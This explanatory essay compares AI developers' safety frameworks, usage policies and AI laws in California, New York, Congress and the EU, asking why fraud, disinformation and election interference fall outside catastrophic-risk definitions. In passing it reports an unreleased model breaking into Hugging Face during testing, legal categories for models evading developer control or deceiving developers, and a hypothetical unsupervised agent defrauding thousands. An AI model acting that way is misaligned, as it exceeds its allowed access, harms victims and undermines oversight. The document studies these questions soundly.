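# Diffuse misuse of AI: why fraud, disinformation and election interference are left to usage policies rather than catastrophic-risk frameworks

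## What are safety frameworks, and what do they leave to usage policies?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of rules about the harm those models could do. A safety framework covers severe risks. It sets out which dangers the company tests its models for and what safeguards must be in place before it continues developing a model or releases it. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. The company enforces it by training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring use, and banning accounts.

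The standard example of a risk covered by safety frameworks is help with a biological weapon. Fraud, disinformation and election interference are mostly left to usage policies. This matters in practice because a developer can hold back a model's release under its framework, while a usage policy governs how customers use a model they already have.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's safety framework is called the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's the *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's the *Frontier Safety Framework*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published texts, most of which follow much the same steps.

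The developer first identifies a risk by writing a threat model, which describes a plausible route by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. The severity threshold, which sets how much death, injury or loss counts as severe, differs between laws and frameworks. The three routes that METR found most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a short list of this kind, called Tracked Categories.

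For each risk, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that obliges it to add safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novice could have had with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Both levels depend on what a model could do rather than on actual misuse, so a company can check for them before anyone uses the model.

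The next step is testing. A careless test will understate what a model can do, so testers try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any one such test as a lower bound on the model's ability, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law. Its models first go through automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. Experts may then probe the model by hand, and outside organisations may run slower and more expensive trials. In some cases where OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has acted as though the model had.

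A model over the threshold needs two main types of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others apply to the product, such as filters that block dangerous requests or limits on who can use certain abilities.

Last, the company decides whether to go ahead. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical must have them while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

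A recent case shows how this can delay a developer's work and add to its expenses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this in August and paused work on the model. In the same period, another of its models, which was unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training and made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. OpenAI also announced that it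 would rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

Developers write their own frameworks and can change them, so a framework is not a hard barrier. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks than before but finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds or independent audits, and some leave unclear who has the authority to decide.

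### How many developers have one

METR counts twelve developers with safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The count dates from December 2025 and was still on METR's page in November 2026. Also in late 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the number at "at least 12", more than double the number before 2025.

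More companies have promised a safety framework than the twelve that have published one. Sixteen made the promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six signatories that had not published a framework as of December 2025, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. A developer with no framework may still have a usage policy, since any company that sells access to a model needs terms for its customers.

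### Usage policies and the teams behind them

A usage policy mostly sets rules for customers rather than assessing risks. OpenAI forbids using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", as well as for academic dishonesty and election interference. Some of the rules cover legal conduct. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* says customers may not use its models to produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the messages are true.

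Anthropic has further rules for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It bars customers from using agents to build websites that mimic real ones, rig online polls, run several accounts to escape detection, or automate an influence operation.

In most technology companies, trust and safety teams enforce usage policies by detecting, investigating and stopping abuse of a product by its users. At Anthropic, the Safeguards Team builds the detection and monitoring used to enforce its policy. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. This figure is not a count of crimes, because Anthropic also acts against accounts that breach its terms of service or its limits on where it offers the product.

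Enforcing usage policies sometimes depends more on investigation than on filtering. In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of bans that followed investigations. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) lists those banned as including romance scammers, people who posed as law firms or US officials, and accounts tied to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Many of these people also used social media accounts and other tools, which a model developer can only partly see.

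### Diffuse misuse

Most of these cases are small. Diffuse misuse is harmful use made up of many separate acts, each too small to count as a catastrophe. It has five main kinds.

Fraud and impersonation include romance scams, fake invoices and the use of a cloned voice to ask a relative for money. Influence operations are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion or an election, for instance through hundreds of fake social media accounts that all favour the same side. Election interference overlaps with influence operations but also includes acts aimed at the vote itself, such as telling people the wrong polling day. Sexual deepfakes are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent. Routine cybercrime includes phishing emails, common malware and computer break-ins that use well-known methods.

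Cybercrime is harder to classify than the other misuses in this group, because nearly every safety framework also covers cyberattacks. Developers divide cyber risks by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of cyber risk, and the lowest includes help with known methods of attack, even where a campaign hits several organisations. The higher tiers are for models that can automate attacks on well-defended targets or discover new flaws by themselves. Using a chatbot to polish phishing emails therefore falls in the lowest tier, however many emails a gang sends.

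Companies also differ in which risks they cover in safety frameworks and which they leave to usage policies. METR notes that Cohere's framework covers malware and child sexual exploitation, and that NVIDIA's includes persuasion and large-scale discrimination. Google DeepMind's has a category for harmful manipulation, the misuse of models to change beliefs or behaviour at large scale. OpenAI used to track persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* but removed it in 2025, a change it explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. Its legal-compliance document does list harmful manipulation, with election interference as an example, but OpenAI argues there that many of these risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand.

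The companies are open about this division. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the purpose of the company's framework "is to focus on catastrophic risks" and that the framework was not the whole of safety at OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Anthropic likewise limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

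### Two cases

Two invented cases show how a company divides risks between its safety framework and its usage policies. Suppose a developer with rules like those of OpenAI and Anthropic has trained a new model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The model also writes very good scam messages, and 100,000 people will use it for that after release.

Testers find the pathogen problem before any customer uses the model. People with a basic science education get much further with the model's help than without it, which puts the model over a capability threshold, so the safety framework applies. At Anthropic, the safeguards for this threshold include filters that screen for weapons-related requests, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. Staff write up the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who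 is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the safety case is good enough and inform the board. If their argument relies heavily on the claim that rival models pose the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company does not release a model if it judges the remaining risk too high.

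So the pathogen risk can delay or stop the launch, and monitoring continues afterwards. Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold include quickly detecting people who break the usage policy. This makes the usage policy one of the framework's tools, and it means the trust and safety team works on the pathogen problem too.

The scam messages are handled differently. Most of the 100,000 people ask for things that look ordinary, such as a polite reminder about an unpaid bill or a warm letter from an engineer working abroad. No capability threshold covers writing such a letter, so the testers have nothing to measure the model against, and the launch goes ahead. The usage policy forbids what these people are doing. The model refuses the ones who state their purpose outright. Automated monitoring flags some of the others, and investigators may find that 300 accounts belong to one gang and ban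 them together. A trust and safety team, or software it has built, makes each of these decisions after release, usually after some of the messages have gone out. The rules allow the executives to delay a model because of scams, but no test or threshold obliges them to consider it.

If each of the 100,000 users scammed victims out of $5,000 over a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $500 million, though the typical decision at the company would have concerned one account and a few thousand dollars. If the model had helped one person do $500 million of damage in an afternoon, the company's leaders would have wanted to know why nobody had tested for it. Should harm that accumulates in small amounts be treated the same way as harm that happens all at once?

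## How do laws and frameworks define a catastrophe?

American lawmakers have mostly treated harm that accumulates in small amounts differently from harm that happens all at once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first state law on severe AI risks, requires companies to plan for "catastrophic risk" but defines the term in a way that excludes nearly all diffuse misuse. New York has since adopted that definition, and members of Congress have borrowed from it. The European Union's definition is much broader, and AI companies have their own.

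### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, available in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets several conditions that a risk must meet in full to count as catastrophic.

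To meet the severity threshold, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. A fall in share prices does not count towards the billion, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 legislative analysis, *SB 53*. A stolen election would not count either, unless it led to deaths, injuries or property losses. Most of the harm from influence operations and sexual deepfakes therefore falls outside the definition, however it accumulated.

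The deaths or losses must also arise "from a single incident". This single-incident test stops anyone from reaching the threshold by adding up separate events. The Act's list of definitions does not include "incident".

The developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. The Act excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form outside an AI model. This exclusion matters for fraud because anyone can find the text of an old romance scam online.

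Last, the incident must involve a frontier model in one of three kinds of conduct:

- **Weapons assistance:** giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Autonomous crime:** carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
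- **Loss of control:** evading the control of its developer or user.

Fraud can count as autonomous crime because the Act's definition of theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means taking people's property by lying to them. But this applies only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. A scammer who asks a chatbot for a letter, reads it and sends it is supervising the theft, so an ordinary scam with AI help is outside the definition however much money it brings in.

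Under the definition, a model that helps a person make a nerve agent can pose a catastrophic risk even if it only gives advice. A model that only helps a person steal from pensioners or plan a cyberattack is not covered, though one that carries out a cyberattack alone is.

### What developers have to report

The Act's main duties all depend on this definition. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, which the Act defines as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. A company could do all this without testing whether its model is good at fraud.

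Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, so the $1 billion threshold, the single-incident test and the list of conduct apply here too. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

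If a developer discovers that its customers have used its model to write letters for scams that caused $2 billion in losses, the Act does not require the developer to tell the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary would probably not include losses like these.

### How the wording narrowed

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered more fraud. That draft counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the same Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). US federal fraud statutes punish a "scheme or artifice to defraud", and a gang that cheats thousands of people under one plan is running one scheme. The July wording would therefore have allowed a regulator to add up the victims' losses.

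The July draft also allowed for more human involvement than the final Act does. It covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack, and it covered theft with "limited human intervention", whereas the Act covers theft only when there is no meaningful human oversight. The Act is broader on deaths and injuries, with a threshold of more than 50 people instead of the draft's more than 100.

By September, the bill no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's supporters had narrowed it in several ways "to address opposition concerns", including by "narrowing and refining various definitions". The committee explained why the bill covers the conduct it does, but in explaining the definition it gave no reason for limiting the harm to a single incident.

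The committee's reasoning about conduct started from marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Newsom's working group on frontier AI recommended this approach. The committee argued that each kind of conduct on the list would once have required expert knowledge, and that models can commit crimes and deceive people in new ways because they need little or no human prompting.

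This is a fair reason to leave out a chatbot that polishes scam letters, since scammers could already write them, but it doesn't justify refusing to add up the thefts of a model that works alone. The committee itself treated the ability to work alone as new, and a model that can steal from one person without supervision can presumably steal from others too.

The definition leaves out smaller harms that the committee's analysis discusses, including cloned voices in financial scams and bots that pose as people to change minds on the discussion site Reddit. The analysis warns that this kind of exploitation, at scale, "could undermine democratic institutions".

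Opponents still thought the definition was too broad. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's floor vote in early September, quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, as calling the definition "vague and overreaching". The association objected to the wording on how likely harm must be and to the inclusion of abstract risks such as a model evading human control. It did not object to adding up losses in the quoted letter.

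### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had no single-incident test. It used the term "critical harm", which meant that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that committed a crime with no meaningful human intervention. This definition also excluded human scammers, but it did not prevent the state from adding up an unsupervised model's separate thefts to reach $1 billion.

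Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments of March 2026 align the Act with SB 53. They adopt California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its single-incident requirement, and take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report the same critical safety incidents in both states, but within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

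In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared it with the laws in California and New York and with a bill that had passed in Illinois. The draft followed the state texts closely, but its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The comparison gives no reason for the omission, which may have been accidental.

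The single-incident test returned in July, when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. It appears in both the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the official summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill also keeps the list of autonomous crimes, including theft by false pretense.

The bill widened the reporting duty, though. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. For instance, a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The fourth kind, harm from a catastrophic risk, still has the single-incident test, so the wider duty would cover little fraud.

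The test would also affect how the FRONTIER Act weighs a model's harms against its benefits. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That comparison can include small benefits spread over millions of users, such as an hour saved, but it includes harms only when a single incident causes $1 billion in damage or harms more than 50 people. A model that saved each of its users a little money and cost other people a little more could pass easily.

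*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that would give the government more power over models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. How these bills define a dangerous model could determine whether the regulator may stop a release over fraud or must leave the matter to the company.

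The SAFE AI Act might also cover small harms through liability. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and lawsuits can deal with losses one victim at a time. But a customer's deliberate scam is hardly an unintended action, so liability would help most where a model had cheated people without being told to.

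Anthropic has proposed a narrower rule than any of the federal bills. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) also reported. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to a summary of the Politico story, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That list does not include theft, even theft by an unsupervised model.

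### The European definition

The American and European approaches have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. The two approaches differ over which harms the frameworks should cover.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which roughly means through all the products and services built on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and does not require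 the harm to come from a single incident. It also does not distinguish between a model that acts alone and one that helps a criminal.

The examples of systemic risks in the Act's preamble include major accidents, but also negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The last two would rarely meet California's definition.

Reach also helps determine which models the rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the working group's account of other criteria European regulators may use, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The number of users is a sensible measure for assessing the risk of many small harms, but it is much less useful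 for judging whether one person could use the model to make a pathogen.

The European definition is broad but vague. A developer can argue that fraud is not "specific to" the abilities of advanced models, because older and weaker ones also write good scam letters. The definition also contains no numbers, which makes it hard to show that a company has missed something, whereas a court can check a figure such as $1 billion. The EU has since published a Code of Practice that gives developers a shorter list of risks to assess.

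### What the companies count as severe

OpenAI's threshold is far higher than California's. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the money threshold is 200 times SB 53's.

OpenAI's definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so its wording allows many small losses to add up to severe harm. But the company also applies five criteria when choosing which risks to track, and one concerns how suddenly the harm occurs.

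Anthropic used to give similar figures. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Version 3.4 sets no figure. The company can therefore treat an unusual harm as catastrophic without first estimating the deaths or damage, but outsiders have no figure to hold it to if it decides that a harm is not catastrophic.

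Neither company can rely only on its own definition, because SB 53 applies to large developers whatever their frameworks contain. OpenAI has to address the risk of a $1 billion cyberattack by an unsupervised model, even though its own threshold for severe harm is much higher. Neither SB 53 nor the companies' frameworks require them to do anything about fraud carried out by human scammers.

### A $2.4 billion fraud

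If criminals used one AI model to help carry out 300,000 scams in a year, and each victim lost $8,000, the losses would total $2.4 billion. Whether they met California's $1 billion threshold would depend on whether the law's wording allowed the scams to be counted together, because a single scam would cause only 1/125,000 of that amount.

Victims could lose the money in two ways. In one, a large gang uses a chatbot to write and translate messages, while its members choose the victims, carry on the conversations and collect the money. In the other, someone gives an AI agent a bank account, tells it to make money and stops supervising it. The agent finds the victims, lies to them and takes their payments by itself.

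| Definition | Gang using a chatbot | One unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act | Not covered, because people supervise the thefts | Covered only if 300,000 thefts are one incident |
| July 2025 draft of SB 53 | Covered only if the gang leaves most of the work to the model | Covered, as one scheme |
| Original RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered |
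| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not covered | Not covered, unless the agent evades its developer's controls |
| EU AI Act | Arguable, since older models can also write scam letters | Probably covered, if the effect on the EU market is large enough |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Too small | Too small |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | For the company to judge | For the company to judge |

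Under most of the American texts, whether a theft by an AI agent counts as a catastrophe depends mainly on whether a person was overseeing the agent. An agent that steals $2.4 billion on its own might count, but the same agent would not if a human supervisor read its messages and approved its targets, even though the victims would lose the same amount. SB 53 does not define "meaningful" oversight, so it is unclear how little supervision would be enough to stay outside the law, or whether checking a weekly total would suffice.

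To reach OpenAI's threshold through scams of this size, criminals would need about 25 million victims.

The gang is also an easier case for these definitions, because it is one organisation with one plan. If 3,000 scammers who had never met used the same model to cheat 100 people each, the total would still be $2.4 billion. Even the July draft's "scheme, or course of conduct" would not obviously cover them, since they share only a supplier and have no common scheme. Their case is closer to what a company's trust and safety team deals with from day to day.

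### When are many thefts one incident?

For the unsupervised agent, the answer under SB 53 depends on a phrase that the Act does not define. Courts have had to interpret a similar term in insurance policies. Many policies set a limit or deductible for each "occurrence", so insurers and their customers often go to court over how many occurrences there were.

The most famous of these disputes followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Larry Silverstein's company had recently leased the World Trade Center and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Two aircraft hit the towers about 17 minutes apart. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if that was one occurrence, and up to twice as much if it was two.

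Some of the insurers had agreed to a form that defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the attacks were a single occurrence under this definition. Other insurers had no such definition, and in 2004 a jury found that for nine of them the attacks were two occurrences.

Disputes about many small losses are closer to the scam case. General Electric wanted to treat a huge number of claims from people exposed to asbestos in its turbines as one occurrence. New York's highest court refused in 2007, after considering whether the injuries were close together in time and place and part of one unbroken chain of causes. Because the claimants had worked at different sites in different years, the court treated each person's exposure as a separate occurrence. By that reasoning, 300,000 scam victims in different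 towns over a year would seem to count as 300,000 incidents.

By contrast, a California appeals court held in *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996) that a series of thefts under one organised scheme could be a single occurrence. Thieves had stolen diesel fuel from a company hundreds of times, and its insurers argued that they owed nothing because each theft was smaller than the deductible. An AI agent that follows one instruction from one owner looks a lot like an organised scheme, even if no person coordinates its actions.

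Insurance cases are only a rough guide to SB 53. Judges in those cases interpret a contract, and many resolve doubts in favour of the customer. Judges interpreting a statute may look at its drafting history, which here favours a narrow reading. The July draft included the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which the legislature later removed. A developer's lawyers would argue that the legislature meant to exclude the kind of fraud those words had covered.

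A supporter of the wider reading could reply that the Act must list theft by false pretense for a reason, and that a single deception rarely takes $1 billion. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because single thefts of that size do happen. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after tricking its staff into approving a transfer. The Act would still cover cases like that under the narrow reading.

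The insurance cases give little support, on either reading, for treating the thefts by 3,000 unrelated scammers as a single incident, because the thefts have no common plan. A court could rule either way on the single agent, though the deleted words make the narrow reading more likely. In the meantime, developers decide how to read "single incident" when they choose which risks to assess. A company that reads it narrowly has less to test and publish, and a court will consider the question only if California's attorney general sues.

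From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

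## Why do developers keep persuasion and fraud out of their frameworks?

From December 2023 until April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework treated persuasion as a risk that could justify holding back a model. The company then moved persuasion to its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe risks, but did not explain which criteria it failed. Most other large developers had never included persuasion or fraud in their frameworks. They similarly reason that a framework is for extreme dangers and that other rules deal with the rest.

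### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation with one person. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. The company therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match:

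- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- **High:** the influence of a "country-wide change agent", which could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** enough to get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

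The category covered fraud as well as politics. OpenAI expected a model rated Medium to significantly aid typical scams, and compared it to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below in every category once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or below. A High score for persuasion would therefore have prevented release, just as a High score for biological weapons would have.

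Some models came within one level of that limit. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion in the system card, or safety report, that it published with the model in December 2024. In one test, OpenAI compared the model's arguments with those people had written on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In another, called MakeMePay, the model played a con artist and tried to get a second model to hand over money. OpenAI concluded that o1 was about as persuasive as human writers but did not outperform the best of them.

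Concern about persuasion also led OpenAI to restrict a model's release. In February 2025 it made the model behind deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, available only in ChatGPT. It kept the model out of its API, the service other companies use to build on its models, while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

### Why OpenAI removed it

Two months later, OpenAI published a new version of the framework without the category. In its announcement, the company said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

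The new version also lets OpenAI release a model rated High if it has adequate safeguards, whereas a High rating previously ruled out a release. Keeping persuasion in the framework would therefore have restricted the company less than it did before.

OpenAI gave its reasons in a single paragraph. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on content provenance, which means recording where an image or video came from. It added that the framework covers only severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Provenance records can help a viewer check whether a video is genuine, but they do little about a persuasive argument that someone copies from a chatbot as plain text.

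Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that experts disagreed about the change. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, described the change more than he criticised it. He said OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or cover it in its usage rules, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue". Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects faked media, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming increasingly persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored the danger to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments.

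Radsch's objection is a good argument for protecting those groups, but it does not show that the harm would be severe in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI could accept the whole objection and still leave persuasion to its usage policy.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" over a different change, the removal of a requirement to test models given further training for a particular purpose. He was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

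An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the removal of persuasion. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and said persuasion is harder to test before release than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the most specific objection. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that society and other OpenAI teams could deal with persuasion at the Medium risk level. But he argued that society could not cope with a model at Critical, even if people knew about it and prepared in advance. He also thought OpenAI should not pass on responsibility for High, and that a company has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

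This objection is stronger because it is based on OpenAI's own levels. Voters can learn to distrust anonymous accounts, and banks can train their staff to spot scams. But if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their interests, it could also convince the officials and bank staff who were supposed to stop it. OpenAI could reply that no model is near this level, but that would be a reason to keep measuring rather than to drop the category.

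OpenAI also had the less demanding option of making persuasion a Research Category. The 2025 framework created these categories for risks that do not meet its criteria but could still cause severe harm, and OpenAI studies them without setting a full threshold for each. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group, and Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's own model o3 had recommended at least the same for persuasion. OpenAI did not explain why it left persuasion out of this group too.

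### Persuasion and the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
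4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using tools from around 2021, at the same scale, with the same kind of perpetrator or for the same cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI has not published how it applied these to persuasion, so its reasoning has to be reconstructed from the definitions.

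Persuasion could meet the plausibility criterion. During a pandemic, for instance, a campaign that convinced enough people to refuse a vaccine could lead to thousands of deaths. This causal chain is long and depends on many people's choices, but OpenAI requires only that someone can identify it.

It is less clear that the risk from persuasion can be measured. OpenAI's tests of o1 showed that researchers can compare a model's arguments with human ones, but not what would happen if a campaign used those arguments on a whole country. That depends on how many people pay attention and what they hear from the other side. Tests on biological weapons are also indirect, but one successful attack could cause a catastrophe, whereas changing one person's mind has almost no effect on an election.

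The main political harms also fit poorly with OpenAI's severity threshold. As under California's law, a stolen election would count only if it led to consequences such as a war or an economic crisis.

Persuasion is arguably a net new risk, even though propaganda is old. Russia's Internet Research Agency was already running fake American accounts before the 2016 presidential election, but it employed hundreds of people. If a model let three people run a similar operation, with a separate conversation for every voter, both the kind of perpetrator and the cost would be new.

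The case for including persuasion is usually weakest on speed, because opinions tend to change slowly and opponents can reply or expose the campaign. Elections are a partial exception, because a false story the day before the vote leaves little time to reply and countries rarely rerun elections. OpenAI's criterion could cover that case, but only if the election result led to harm above its severity threshold.

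### Mass fraud and the five criteria

Mass fraud has a stronger case for counting as severe because its losses are already measured in dollars, and OpenAI's definition allows many small losses to be added together. The route to severe harm is also easy to describe, since the same scam only has to succeed many times. This doesn't establish that losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers could measure part of the risk. MakeMePay was a simple test of fraud, and a better one might give an agent a budget and record how much money it took from simulated victims. The results would be less useful for estimating total losses, which also depend on how many criminals use the model and how many payments banks block.

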